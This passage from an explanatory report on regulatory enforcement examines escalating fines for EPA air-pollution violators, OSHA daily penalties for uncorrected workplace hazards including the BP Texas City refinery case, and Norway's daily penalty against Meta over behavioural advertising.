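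Each quarter, 1.64% of regular violators become HPVs. For a plant that never invests or otherwise returns to compliance, this small risk raises the expected cost of doing nothing from $48,000 to about $850,000, well above the price of the repair. The threat is weaker in practice because some regular violators return to compliance without a large investment. Even so, almost all of the pressure on a regular violator comes from the penalties it would face as an HPV.

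### What would happen without escalation

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) used the fitted model to simulate rules that EPA has never used. Their published paper estimates that if enforcement did not escalate and regulators collected the same total in fines, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. It estimates that preventing this rise without escalation would require regulators to collect 519% more in fines. The working paper, which gives the details, put the two increases at 167% and 533%. Its results for the version of the model in which plants' costs differ are as follows.

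| Average per plant per quarter | Existing rules | Flat fines, same total | Flat fines, same pollution | Double fines for HPVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plants that are HPVs | 1.3% | 30.1% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Chance of an inspection | 9.3% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| Average fine | $300 | $300 | $1,900 | $350 |
| Damage from pollution | $1.51 million | $3.97 million | $1.51 million | $1.47 million |

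The 164% increase is so large partly because the simulated regulator cannot collect more in total fines as violations spread. Under the existing rules, about 5% of plants are in violation at any time, and they pay an average of roughly $6,300 a quarter. When fines are flat, some plants with expensive repairs no longer find it worthwhile to invest and stay in violation. The same total in fines is then spread over more violators, so each pays less and has even less reason to invest. In the end, about a third of all plants are in violation, each paying around $900 a quarter. A real regulator would probably raise its fines long before violations became that common.

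With flat fines, regulators would have to charge every violator about $35,000 a quarter to keep pollution at its existing level, which is why fines would rise by 519%. The law would have allowed this, since the maximum fine for a single day in 2011 was higher than $35,000. But regulators are reluctant to fine first-time violators as much as HPVs.

Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for HPVs reduces the damage by less than 3%, so most of the benefit comes from having a serious second stage at all.

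Blundell and colleagues also simulated fines equal to the extra harm that each violator's pollution causes, as the simplest economic theory recommends. These fines would cut pollution damage by 13%, but the average fine would be 182 times as high as under the existing rules. When the researchers scaled the fines down to keep total pollution at its existing level, regulators still had to collect 413% more in fines than they do now. Harm is a poor basis for escalating fines here because HPVs cause only about twice as much damage as regular violators, while regulators fine them about 13 times as much.

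### How far to trust the simulation

Blundell and colleagues never observed a plant that faced flat fines, so their results depend on their model. Its most important assumption is that costs differ between plants. If all plants are assumed to be alike, ending escalation while keeping total fines the same raises pollution damage by only about 21%, rather than 164%, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no increase. The increase in fines needed to hold pollution steady changes much less, from 533% to about 370%. The conclusion that escalation lets regulators use much smaller fines is therefore safer than the 164% estimate.

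The version with different costs is preferable because the version with identical plants cannot reproduce how often plants invest again soon after an investment. About 30% of investments are followed by another at the same plant within six quarters, compared with 2.3% if investments were random. Even so, the estimated damage of $3.97 million has a standard error of about $1 million, so the 95% range is roughly $2 million to $6 million. Raymond doubted that Harrington's result would hold if firms differed and the regulator did not know their costs. In this model, those conditions make escalation more valuable, because low-cost plants invest early while high-cost plants wait until they face the heavier fines.

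Besides removing the escalation of fines, the simulation sets the cost of HPV status itself to zero, so the 164% combines the effect of the fines with that of the stigma. It keeps the inspection rules unchanged, so plants with worse records still get more inspections. The result therefore does not show what escalating fines would achieve without a public status, or what would happen if inspections stopped escalating too.

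EPA's records do not list plants' investments in repairs, so for their model Blundell and colleagues usually inferred one when a regulator recorded that a violation had been resolved. The finding that investment leads back to compliance is therefore partly built into the measure. To check the measure, they compared it with Texas records of pollution-control equipment. For plants that appeared in both sets of records, 45% of the inferred investments had a matching installation within a year. The rest may reflect other kinds of repair, late records, or no major repair.

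Missing emissions data probably make the 164% estimate too high. EPA's national inventory measures emissions only every three years, and Blundell and colleagues could match it to just 59% of their observations for 2008 and 2011. They gave each simulated plant the average emissions for its status, industry, region and likely harm, so when a plant becomes an HPV in the simulation, its emissions jump to the HPV average. Among utilities, HPVs cause an average of $77.9 million in damage a quarter, compared with $14.9 million for plants in compliance. But utilities that become HPVs may simply be larger, in which case a plant's emissions would rise less than the simulation assumes when its status changes.

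Regulators' discretion could bias the results in either direction. The records name the pollutant for only 14.6% of violations, so the model uses the plant's industry and county to estimate how serious a violation was. If regulators gave HPV status and larger fines to plants with worse violations, the model would wrongly count some of that as escalation. If they instead spared plants they expected to make repairs anyway, the remaining HPVs would be unusually reluctant to make repairs, and the status would look less effective than it is. The model also assumes that plant managers expect the enforcement that the records would predict, but a manager who knows that the local agency rarely follows through would expect less.

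Other omissions probably make escalation look less useful than it is. The model covers only large investments, so it leaves out plants that respond to the threat of escalation with better maintenance. Plants in compliance also make no decisions in the model, although some presumably take care to avoid a first violation.

### A narrower policy since 2014

EPA changed the HPV rules after the period the study covers. The agency cut the ten general criteria to six and dropped the separate ones for emission limits, as Brooks (2014) explained to EPA's regional offices in *Revision of U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Enforcement Response Policy*. To qualify, a breach of an emission limit now normally has to last or recur for at least seven days. None of the six criteria mentions a plant's earlier violations, though regulators can agree to add cases. A plant's record still affects the size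 of its fine through EPA's penalty formula, but it now has less effect on whether the plant becomes an HPV.

EPA dropped the watch list too. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that power companies with plants on the list welcomed the decision, which suggests that they had found the publicity harmful.

The deadlines in the 2014 policy apply to regulators rather than plants. An agency has 45 days to tell a plant about a high priority violation and 180 days to act on it, for instance by issuing an order or referring the case for prosecution. If it has not acted within two years, EPA considers stepping in. The policy sets no deadline for resolving the violation. If an agency handles the case itself, the violation counts as resolved only when the plant has paid all penalties and the agency has confirmed that the plant complies. In a court case, a final order is enough, even if the plant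 has not yet made the required repairs.

Slow enforcement weakens the threat of a penalty, because plant operators who expect years to pass before anyone acts will discount it. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Oversight and Policy for High Priority Violations of Clean Air Act* (2009) warned that late action on high priority violations could undermine deterrence and give violators an unfair economic benefit. The problem persists, according to the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, whose *Louisiana Failing to Require Cleanup of Industrial Air Pollution Violations* (2026) accuses Louisiana's regulator of taking years to respond to violations around Lake Charles, a centre of the petrochemical industry.

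In December 2025 EPA's acting head of enforcement, Craig Pritzlaff, told staff to seek compliance by the quickest and cheapest means. *Reinforcing a "Compliance First" Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025) still allowed immediate formal action against serious or knowing repeat violations, but staff now need headquarters approval before proposing independent audits or monitoring in a settlement. Pritzlaff also announced plans for a single set of criteria for deciding which air, water and waste violations deserve formal enforcement, and told staff to follow existing practice until it was ready. EPA still listed the 2014 High Priority Violation (HPV) policy on its website in June 2026.

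In E&E News' *Trump EPA preaches 'compliance first.' Does that mean enforcement last?*, Larry Starfield, a former senior EPA enforcement official, criticised the new approach. He argued that EPA has to do more than give violators another chance, and that plants that repeatedly pollute too much should have to accept measures such as extra air monitoring.

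## Workplace hazards left uncorrected after the deadline

American workplace-safety law treats employers with past violations more harshly, as EPA does with air polluters. It also penalizes an employer that misses the deadline for correcting a particular hazard it knows about. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces the law, calls this correction "abatement" and can fine the employer for each day that the hazard remains after the abatement date.

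### From citation to failure-to-abate notice

Suppose an inspector finds a punch press without a guard. OSHA sends the employer a citation that describes the violation, proposes a penalty and sets an abatement date. The standard period is 30 days, though some health hazards that need engineering work get more than 100. The employer must post the citation near the machine so that workers also know the date.

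If the employer does not contest the citation within 15 working days, it becomes a final order that the employer can no longer dispute. Within ten days of the abatement date, the employer must certify in writing when and how it corrected the hazard. According to OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the agency's instructions to its staff, a signed statement is enough for most violations. For willful and repeated violations, and usually for the most dangerous of the others, the employer must also send evidence such as photographs or repair bills. If the employer sends nothing, OSHA telephones and allows another week before issuing a citation for the missing paperwork.

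OSHA does not normally revisit an employer that has sent evidence of the repair. It may send an inspector back if the paperwork is missing or inadequate. An employer that has left the hazard in place can either send nothing, which makes a visit more likely, or falsely report a repair, which is a crime.

If the inspector finds the press still unguarded, OSHA can issue a failure-to-abate notice, which carries the daily penalty. OSHA must show that the citation had become final, the abatement date had passed, and the employer had never corrected the hazard. If the employer fitted a guard and later removed it, OSHA can cite a repeat violation instead.

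OSHA calculates the penalty by multiplying a daily amount by the number of days between the abatement deadline and the return visit, normally up to 30. If the deadline passed six weeks before the visit, the employer has already reached the limit when the inspector arrives and owes nothing extra for leaving the hazard uncorrected the next day. OSHA then gives the employer a "reasonable time" before a second visit, which can lead to a second notice and more daily penalties. If an employer flagrantly ignores a citation, OSHA can ask a federal appeals court to order the repair, and an employer that disobeys the order is in contempt.

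OSHA can reduce the daily penalty if an employer has partly fixed the hazard, so one that has guarded three of five presses might pay 60% less. An official can also waive the penalty if the employer tried to fix the hazard and reasonably believed it had succeeded. The waiver makes wrongful charges less likely, and such charges would weaken the incentive to repair.

New York penalizes state and local government employers, such as school districts and fire departments, only to make them correct violations. According to OSHA's *FY 2024 Follow-up Federal Annual Monitoring Evaluation (FAME) Report* (2025), state law does not allow a fine for the first finding of a violation. The state can charge a daily penalty only if the employer then fails to correct it.

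### How a contest delays the deadline

If an employer contests a citation in good faith, and not solely to gain time or avoid penalties, the abatement period does not begin until the case ends. An independent tribunal, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, hears these cases. If a citation allows 30 days for a repair and the case takes two years, the employer has two years and 30 days to make the repair without a daily penalty. The U.S. Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, has acknowledged that contested cases can stay open for several years.

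The delay applies only if the employer disputes the violation or the deadline. An employer that disputes only the size of the penalty still has to fix the hazard on time. Employers can also ask for a later date if circumstances beyond their control hold up the work, and workers can challenge a date they think is too late.

The main argument for the delay is that a repair may be expensive and hard to undo. If the tribunal later finds no violation, the employer has spent the money for nothing. A penalty that grew during the case would also pressure employers to give up good defences. At OSHA's maximum daily rate, the penalty would reach about $12 million over a two-year case without a cap on the total.

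The argument against OSHA's rule is that workers remain exposed to the hazard during the contest, and an injury is harder to undo than a repair. The delay also gives employers a reason to contest even when they expect to lose. At an 8% return, putting off a $5 million repair is worth about $400,000 a year, which could easily exceed the legal fees. The good-faith condition is probably a weak safeguard, since an employer with a large repair to make can usually find something to dispute. Open Casebook's *Chapter 3*, part of an online law textbook, contrasts OSHA's rule with the mine-safety law, in which Congress required operators to correct hazards while they litigate.

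A legislature could also let an employer delay the permanent repair while it contests the citation but require temporary protection, such as taking the press out of service. OSHA can ask for interim measures when it approves a long repair, but its rules on proving that a hazard has been fixed mostly apply only once the citation is final.

### How much an employer can owe

*2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* lists the current maximum penalty for failure to abate as $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days (Gilmore, 2026). One uncorrected item therefore normally costs an employer at most $496,500. The maximum for a single willful or repeated violation is $165,514, about the same as ten days of failure to abate at the maximum daily rate.

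These are the 2025 amounts, because OSHA and EPA both lacked the price data they needed to adjust their penalties for inflation in 2026. An increase of 2.6%, as in 2025, would have added about $430 a day. In July 2025, OSHA also raised the penalty reduction for employers with 11 to 25 employees from 60% to 70%.

The daily penalty depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone and how likely that is. For a serious violation, it ranges from $7,093 to $16,550 before any reduction for the employer's size. The table shows the most an employer would normally owe for one serious item after 30 days.

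| Employees nationwide | Size reduction | Least dangerous serious hazard | Most dangerous hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 70% | $63,840 | $148,950 |
| 26–100 | 30% | $148,950 | $347,550 |
| 101–250 | 10% | $191,510 | $446,850 |
| 251 or more | None | $212,790 | $496,500 |

The penalties chapter of OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* allows no other standard reduction for failure to abate. For an ordinary violation, an employer with a good safety program can get up to 25% off the penalty for good faith, and one with a clean record can get 20% off. An employer can also get a 15% "quick fix" reduction for permanently correcting a less dangerous hazard, usually within five days of the inspection.

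OSHA multiplies the penalty when a violation recurs. An employer with more than 250 workers pays five times the usual amount for the first repeat and ten times for the second, up to the $165,514 maximum. Smaller employers pay twice the usual amount for the first repeat and five times for the second, though OSHA can raise the second multiplier to ten.

Congress told OSHA to consider the danger and the employer's size, good faith and history when setting penalties. That list omits the employer's gain from delay, which is where EPA's calculation starts. The omission matters little for a machine guard that costs a few thousand dollars. But for the $5 million repair, the $496,500 penalty is only a tenth of the cost, and the employer would gain that much by waiting about 15 months. If the employer saw only a 5% chance that OSHA would return, the expected penalty would be about $25,000, which it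 would gain by waiting roughly three weeks.

OSHA can impose daily penalties for more than 30 days if it considers a larger penalty necessary to deter the employer, but it must then use a special procedure for the most serious cases, which requires approval from headquarters.

### The BP refinery in Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured at least 170. BP paid OSHA $21 million and signed an agreement that September that gave it four years to correct the hazards. OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet* records four more fatal accidents at the refinery before the deadline of 22 September 2009.

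OSHA inspected the refinery from May to October 2009 and found that BP had made improvements but left many items uncorrected. On 30 October it issued 270 failure-to-abate notices. Each carried the maximum fine of $7,000 a day for 30 days, according to *US Department of Labor's OSHA issues record-breaking fines to BP*. The fines totaled $56.7 million but fell to $50.6 million after OSHA found that it had counted 29 items twice. OSHA also proposed $30.7 million in fines for 439 new willful violations.

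According to ProPublica, BP at first contested all the penalties. In August 2010 it agreed to pay the full $50.6 million in failure-to-abate penalties and to spend $500 million on safety at the refinery by March 2012. CNNMoney's *BP pays $50 million to settle safety citations* (2010) reported that BP said it had already spent $1 billion on safety and infrastructure there over four years and had fully complied with the 2005 agreement.

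The largest penalty OSHA had ever collected was only about a tenth of the cost of the new repair program. The daily charges had reached their limit before OSHA issued the notices, so the total did not grow during the more than nine months before the settlement. Without the 30-day limit, 241 items at $7,000 a day would have added about $1.7 million a day. If BP had corrected none of them, the added charges would have reached about $480 million by the settlement, nearly as much as the cost of the repairs. BP agreed to the repairs in a negotiation in which it also faced the willful citations and continued public attention, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the daily penalty contributed.

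### How often OSHA uses the penalty

Failure-to-abate penalties are rare. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* (2021), counted 942,193 violations at manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2012, in the 29 states where federal OSHA inspects private employers. Of these, 3,636, about 1 in 250, led to a failure-to-abate penalty.

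OSHA may issue few failure-to-abate citations because most employers fix the hazard. Another possible reason is that OSHA seldom checks, since follow-up visits made up only 4.4% of inspections. Two veteran OSHA administrators gave Mendeloff and colleagues a third reason: inspectors sometimes choose a repeat citation because it is easier to prove. A failure-to-abate citation requires showing that the employer never corrected the hazard, while a repeat citation requires showing only that the violation is there again. About 30% of the 14,020 repeat violations, or roughly 4,200, came from follow-up inspections, more than all the failure-to-abate cases. A regulator that has to prove a fault persisted without interruption may end up penalizing its recurrence instead.

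Mendeloff and colleagues also calculated how often inspectors cited a plant again for violating the same standard. They covered 91 common safety and health standards and all inspections in the ten years after a violation. For the typical standard, inspectors cited a repeat violation in 4% of these later inspections. The rate rose to 7.6% when the researchers counted only planned inspections by the right kind of specialist, which tend to cover the whole workplace. Rates varied widely among standards, reaching 36% for the general rule on machine guards. But a plant can break that rule with a different machine each time, so these figures do not show how many employers left the original hazard in place.

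In planned and complaint-based safety inspections, plants that had paid more for a violation were 20 to 30% more likely to be cited again under the same standard. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect that inspectors look harder for hazards that previously drew large penalties. They found no sign that employers who contested a citation were more likely to violate the same standard later, but we cannot infer from this how long the hazard remained during the contest.

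The penalties have also tended to be small. According to Open Casebook, the average penalty for failing to obey an abatement order was $7,687 in 2001. Employers could then be fined up to $7,000 a day, usually for no more than 30 days, so the average penalty was less than 4% of the usual maximum.

Settlements and contests had reduced penalties from 2024 inspections by 25.5%, from $460 million to $342 million, according to a tally of OSHA data by Safety Record, a workplace safety website. These totals cover all violations, and there is no separate figure for failure to abate. Employers may not have paid all of the $342 million still on record.

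It is also hard to find out how many hazards employers have corrected. OSHA keeps a case open until it is satisfied that the employer has corrected the hazard, but a local director can justify closing a case without a certificate of correction. OSHA's national summary for the 2025 fiscal year counts inspections but not verified corrections, and OSHA left failure-to-abate cases out of the violation table in its 2015 summary.

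OSHA conducted 30,273 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, 13% fewer than the year before. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that six US senators had released figures showing that inspections fell 20% and fines for severe violations fell 42% in 2025. OSHA still makes follow-up visits. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced that inspectors had found violations involving silica, a dust that scars the lungs, on earlier visits to two makers of stone products in Georgia, and that the companies had not corrected them.

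### The Severe Violator Enforcement Program

In 2010, OSHA began the Severe Violator Enforcement Program to concentrate follow-up inspections on the worst employers. An employer enters the program after certain willful, repeated or failure-to-abate violations, for instance if a worker has died. OSHA puts the employer on a public list, must try to inspect it again, and may inspect its other sites. Being on the list is part of the penalty, as with the high priority status for air polluters. The program at first covered mainly especially dangerous hazards, but OSHA extended it to all hazards in 2022, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA expands its Severe Violator Enforcement Program*.

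OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program White Paper* (2013) reviewed the program's first 191 cases. By February 2012, OSHA had completed follow-up inspections in 39 of them and had tried and failed to inspect in another 56. Fifty-two of the failed attempts were in construction, where the employer had often finished the job and moved on. Some construction companies had promised in a settlement to tell OSHA about their next site but did not. Others returned their citations unopened. OSHA counted a failed attempt as meeting the follow-up requirement.

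Employers contested 44% of severe violator cases, compared with 8% of all OSHA inspections that led to citations. OSHA expected a difference because these employers faced much larger penalties. A tougher penalty can therefore delay a repair, because while an employer contests the citation, it does not have to correct the hazard and OSHA cannot make the follow-up visit.

OSHA considered the program a strong start, partly because none of the follow-up inspections had led to another severe violator case. That standard is easy to meet, since an employer could leave a hazard in place without qualifying as a severe violator again. OSHA did not report how many of the 39 employers had corrected the original hazards. It obtained stricter terms in 67 settlements, such as safety training, outside audits or a safety consultant.

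There seems to be no better evaluation. Several years later, Thomas Kochan, a management professor at MIT, told the trade magazine ISHN that "there hasn't been a really good objective evaluation".

### What inspections, fines and publicity achieve

Researchers know more about whether enforcement prevents injuries than about whether it speeds up repairs. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26%. There was no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Because the agency chose at random, the inspections very probably caused the improvement. But an inspection combines advice,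 a citation and sometimes a fine, and the study cannot separate their effects.

Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, studied a federal program that sent letters and inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. Neither the randomized trial of 2,520 workplaces nor a second comparison of 7,045 found a statistically significant effect on compliance or safety. Peto and colleagues note that the results rule out only effects larger than the margins of error, so a modest benefit is still possible.

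Haviland and colleagues (2012) came closer to studying the fine itself in *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates, 1998–2005*, which followed manufacturers in Pennsylvania. Inspections that led to penalties reduced injuries by 19 to 24% a year over the next two years at workplaces with 20 to 250 employees. Inspections without penalties had no such effect. This fits Shimshack and Ward's finding that paper mills responded to fines but not to warnings. However, OSHA fines employers when it finds serious hazards, so the fined workplaces also had more to fix, and some of the improvement may have come from learning about the hazards.

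ISHN's *Study* (2015) summarized a wider research review that found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries. The mere possibility of an inspection or fine had less effect.

Publicity seems to influence employers that OSHA has not inspected. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices generally issued a press release when a proposed penalty passed a cutoff of around $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared cases just above and just below the cutoff. The penalties were almost the same, so any later difference probably came from the press release, and the comparison does not measure the effect of the fine. After a release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

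None of these studies tests a daily penalty. They cover inspections, one-time fines and press releases, and mostly measure injuries or new violations instead of how long employers take to correct a known hazard. In August 2016, the maximum penalty for failure to abate rose from $7,000 to $12,471 a day, but OSHA's other maximum penalties rose by the same proportion on the same date. A simple comparison of repairs before and after the increase therefore could not isolate the effect of the higher daily rate.

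## Norway's daily penalty against Meta

In 2023, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, imposed a penalty of NOK 1 million a day on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for disobeying a privacy order. The penalty kept growing while Meta challenged it in court, whereas OSHA's daily penalty normally cannot start while an employer contests the citation. Meta did not comply during the 82 days the penalty ran, and an appeals board later annulled the whole sum.

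### From an Irish fine to a Norwegian ban

The dispute was about behavioural advertising, which means choosing ads based on what people do online. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data this way. Norway applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. Meta had not asked for consent and argued that the ads were part of its contract with users. Ireland's regulator, which takes the lead on Meta because the company's European head office is in Dublin, rejected this argument and announced fines of €390 million in January 2023. Meta then claimed a different basis, its "legitimate interest" in advertising, and kept showing the ads.

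On 4 July 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a German case, that Meta could not normally rely on either argument and needed users' consent. Ten days later, Datatilsynet banned Meta from relying on those two arguments to use Norwegians' data for behavioural advertising. "We cannot wait any longer," Tobias Judin, the head of Datatilsynet's international section, told Reuters. Meta could still ask for consent, or choose ads using details people had put in their profiles, such as their age.

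Datatilsynet would normally have had to leave the case to the Irish regulator. The GDPR lets a national authority act alone in an emergency, but only within its own country and for at most three months. The daily penalty could not outlast the ban, so its total was capped from the start.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Penalty so far (NOK) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Datatilsynet adopts the ban and threatens a daily penalty | 0 |
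| 1 August | Meta announces that it intends to ask European users for consent | 0 |
| 7 August | Datatilsynet decides to impose the penalty | 0 |
| 14 August | The penalty starts | 1 million |
| 6 September | The Oslo District Court refuses to suspend it | 24 million |
| 26 September | Datatilsynet asks for a Europe-wide decision | 44 million |
| 27 October | The European Data Protection Board decides on a Europe-wide ban | 75 million |
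| 30 October | Meta announces a choice between consenting and paying | 78 million |
| 3 November | The penalty ends | 82 million |
| 10 November | The Irish regulator imposes the Europe-wide ban | 82 million |

Meta objected that it had already promised to ask for consent, according to ITPro's *Meta faces $100,000 daily fine for harvesting user data to power ads*. Datatilsynet answered that Meta had not said when or how it would ask, and that the ads were illegal in the meantime. The Oslo court sided with the regulator, according to JURIST's *Norway court upholds ban on Meta Platforms' behavioral marketing* (2023).

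Datatilsynet then turned to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities decide disputes together. The EDPB could extend the ban but not the daily penalty, because the GDPR does not provide for daily penalties. Reuters' *Norway asks EU regulator to fine Facebook owner Meta over privacy breach* (2023) had suggested that the referral could make the penalty permanent and extend it to the EU. The EDPB gave the Irish regulator two weeks to prohibit the practice across the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), according to its announcement, reproduced in EFDPO's *EDPB Urgent Binding Decision on processing of personal data for behavioural advertising* (2023).

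### What the penalty cost compared with the ads

At the exchange rate on the day of the Oslo ruling, NOK 1 million was worth about $93,200, so the full NOK 82 million came to about $7.6 million.

Meta does not publish its revenue from Norway, so comparing the penalty with that revenue requires assumptions. Suppose 3.5 million people there, a little under two-thirds of the population, used Facebook each month, and each brought in $19 in the third quarter of 2023, roughly Meta's average for Europe, which includes revenue from Instagram. Meta would then have earned $66.5 million from Norway that quarter, or about $723,000 a day, and the penalty would have been 13% of that. Advertisers probably pay more than average to reach Norwegians, who are relatively rich. If each user brought in twice as much, the penalty would have been 6% of revenue.

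Meta could have obeyed and shown other ads, so by delaying it gained only the extra revenue from behavioural targeting. If Meta was certain it would have to pay, the penalty made obeying worthwhile only if the other ads would have earned at least 87% as much as behavioural ads on the lower revenue estimate, or 94% on the higher one. Meta had reason to doubt that it would ever pay, which made the expected penalty smaller.

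Datatilsynet could have set a higher rate, but a much higher one would have been harder to defend as proportionate. Even at NOK 1 million a day, the penalty added up to slightly more than the regulator's 2023 budget of NOK 81.3 million.

### Why Meta switched to consent

Meta announced on 1 August that it intended to ask for consent, six days before Datatilsynet decided to impose the penalty. Datatilsynet had made its threat public two weeks before the announcement, so the threat might have played a part. But Meta promised the change for the whole EEA and Switzerland, which would be out of proportion to a penalty of $93,200 a day in a country with about 1% of the EEA's population. Meta attributed the change to regulatory requirements in the EU, and The News' *Facebook owner Meta faces million-crown daily fine in Norway over privacy violations* links it to an order from the Irish regulator.

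The European Court of Justice's ruling better explains Meta's decision to switch. Four weeks before the announcement, it undermined both of the legal arguments Meta had used. It applied throughout the EU and left consent as the obvious alternative.

The Europe-wide ban may have affected when Meta introduced its new system. The ban covered about 80 times as many people as the Norwegian one, so ignoring it would have put far more revenue at risk. Meta presented the system three days after the EDPB's decision and eleven days before the Irish regulator imposed the ban. However, Meta had discussed a paid version with regulators in September, so the plan predated the EDPB's decision, which at most led Meta to introduce the system sooner.

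Norway still contributed to that ban. After adopting an emergency measure at home, Datatilsynet asked the EDPB for a final decision, and this request started the case. Judin had told Reuters in July that going to the EDPB would put "additional pressure on Meta". But this pressure came from the order, and Datatilsynet could have made the same request without imposing a daily penalty.

Some people argue that the publicity around a daily penalty matters more than the money. The sum was small for Meta, but newspapers around the world reported the threat, the start of the penalty and the court case. Datatilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport for 2024*, counts 5,661 media mentions of the authority in 2023, compared with 4,281 in 2022 and 4,041 in 2024. Those totals cover all its work, but the Meta case probably accounted for a large part of the 2023 increase. Johnson's study of OSHA press releases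 is also good evidence that publicity can change how employers behave.

The Meta case offers little support for the argument about publicity. The company kept showing the ads through almost three months of bad press, and most of its users had few equally good alternatives. The employers Johnson studied also had reason to fear that OSHA would inspect them next, whereas Meta already had regulators' full attention. Publicity may have made other European authorities more willing to act, but they would have learned of the case through the EDPB anyway.

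### A repair that regulators also rejected

From November 2023, adults in the EEA and Switzerland could either consent to behavioural advertising or pay at least €9.99 a month to use Facebook or Instagram without ads. Meta pointed out that the European Court of Justice had mentioned an alternative offered "for an appropriate fee". Datatilsynet doubted that offering this choice was legal, because people who have to pay to refuse may not be consenting freely.

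Whether Meta had remedied the violation therefore remained in dispute. The Norwegian order had prohibited Meta from using two legal grounds to justify behavioural advertising, so Meta could continue the same kind of advertising if it found a valid third ground. A regulator that wants a company to stop a practice has to prohibit the practice itself, or at least specify what would count as a valid replacement.

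Datatilsynet helped write the EDPB's April 2024 opinion on this "consent or pay" model. The opinion concluded that in most cases large platforms will not obtain valid consent if the only alternative is to pay. A year later, the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to it. Forbrukertilsynet (2024), Norway's consumer authority, announced in July 2024 that an international consumer-protection case was also under way.

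In April 2025 the European Commission issued a binding decision under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. It fined Meta €200 million after finding that from March to November 2024 the company had not offered users an equivalent service that used less of their data. By the time of the fine, Meta had cut the subscription price and added a free version with ads that were less personalised, but the Commission was not yet satisfied and warned in June 2025 that daily penalties could follow.

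The Digital Markets Act allows a daily penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide revenue. For Meta, the maximum was about $22 million a day, roughly 240 times the Norwegian rate. In December 2025, before imposing any such penalty, the European Commission announced that Meta would give EU users a new choice from January 2026 between fully personalised ads and ads based on less data. It is impossible to know how much the threat contributed, but a penalty that large could plausibly exceed what Meta would gain by delaying.

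### The appeals board annuls the penalty

In June 2024, Norway's Privacy Appeals Board (Personvernnemnda) ruled that Datatilsynet had never had the power to impose the penalty. The Oslo court had only decided not to suspend the penalty, so Meta could still appeal. According to the board's annual report, *Årsmelding 2024*, the case depended on section 29 of the Norwegian Personal Data Act, which lets Datatilsynet enforce its orders with a coercive penalty. The board interpreted the section narrowly and held that it covers only domestic cases.

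The Appeals Board's main argument was that if lawmakers had wanted section 29 to cover orders made under the GDPR's rules for cross-border cases, they would have explained whether and where a company could appeal. The documents the government had prepared for the Act did not discuss this. A company can normally appeal to the Appeals Board against a coercive penalty, but the same Act prevents the board from reviewing these cross-border orders. The board had already refused to hear Meta's appeal against the ban for this reason. It also relied on the principle that the state needs a clear legal basis before it imposes a burden on anyone.

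The decision did not affect the ban, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norway*, but Meta no longer owed any of the NOK 82 million. It is unclear whether Meta had already paid any of it. The Appeals Board later awarded Meta's Irish and Norwegian companies NOK 1,911,936.30 each in legal costs, about NOK 3.8 million in all.

The chance of having to pay turned out to be zero, so no daily rate would have been high enough to meet the repair condition. Meta could not have been sure of this in 2023, especially after the Oslo court ruled against it. Even so, a penalty based on an untested power gives a company with good lawyers a reason to wait and appeal.

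### The gap between European and national law

The GDPR allows authorities to issue orders and to impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Disobeying an order can also lead to such a fine. But the GDPR lets each country decide whether its authorities can impose daily penalties. France allows them, for example, though Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, did not pay the one it received there.

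In a letter to Norway's justice ministry, Datatilsynet (2024) complained that the Appeals Board's decision had left it with no way to coerce companies in cross-border cases. It could put more pressure on a company that operated only in Norway than on an international competitor serving the same users. Its annual report for 2024 lists one coercive penalty, against a local company, Ringo Askim, for not documenting that it had carried out an order.

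Datatilsynet also argued that fines are no substitute for a daily penalty. The Irish case supports that view, since Meta responded to €390 million in fines by changing its legal argument. The threat of a further fine could in principle work too, since a fine of 4% of Meta's annual revenue would have been more than $4 billion, about 600 times the Norwegian penalty. But a company can give less weight to a fine that may be years away, and the Irish fines came more than four years after the first complaint.

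Datatilsynet asked the ministry to extend section 29 to cross-border cases and to bar the Appeals Board from hearing appeals against the resulting penalties. The Appeals Board had held that when it reviews a penalty, it can also review the order behind it, so a Norwegian body could overturn a decision that authorities across Europe had made together. The objection to the proposal is that companies would lose a cheap way to challenge a penalty, although they could still go to court.

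The law does not appear to have changed. The justice ministry's proposal, *Forslag til endringer i personopplysningsloven* (Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet, 2026), would incorporate new EU rules on cross-border privacy cases, and the ministry wrote that it had not identified a need for other changes. Norwegian newspapers have also adopted the "consent or pay" model. In June 2026, Digi.no's *Datatilsynet åpner tilsyn med Schibsted* (2026) reported that Datatilsynet was investigating the publisher Schibsted, which charges readers of its regional papers who refuse tracking. Schibsted denies breaking the law. If the case counts as domestic, Datatilsynet could enforce an order against Schibsted with a daily penalty that it could not use against Meta.

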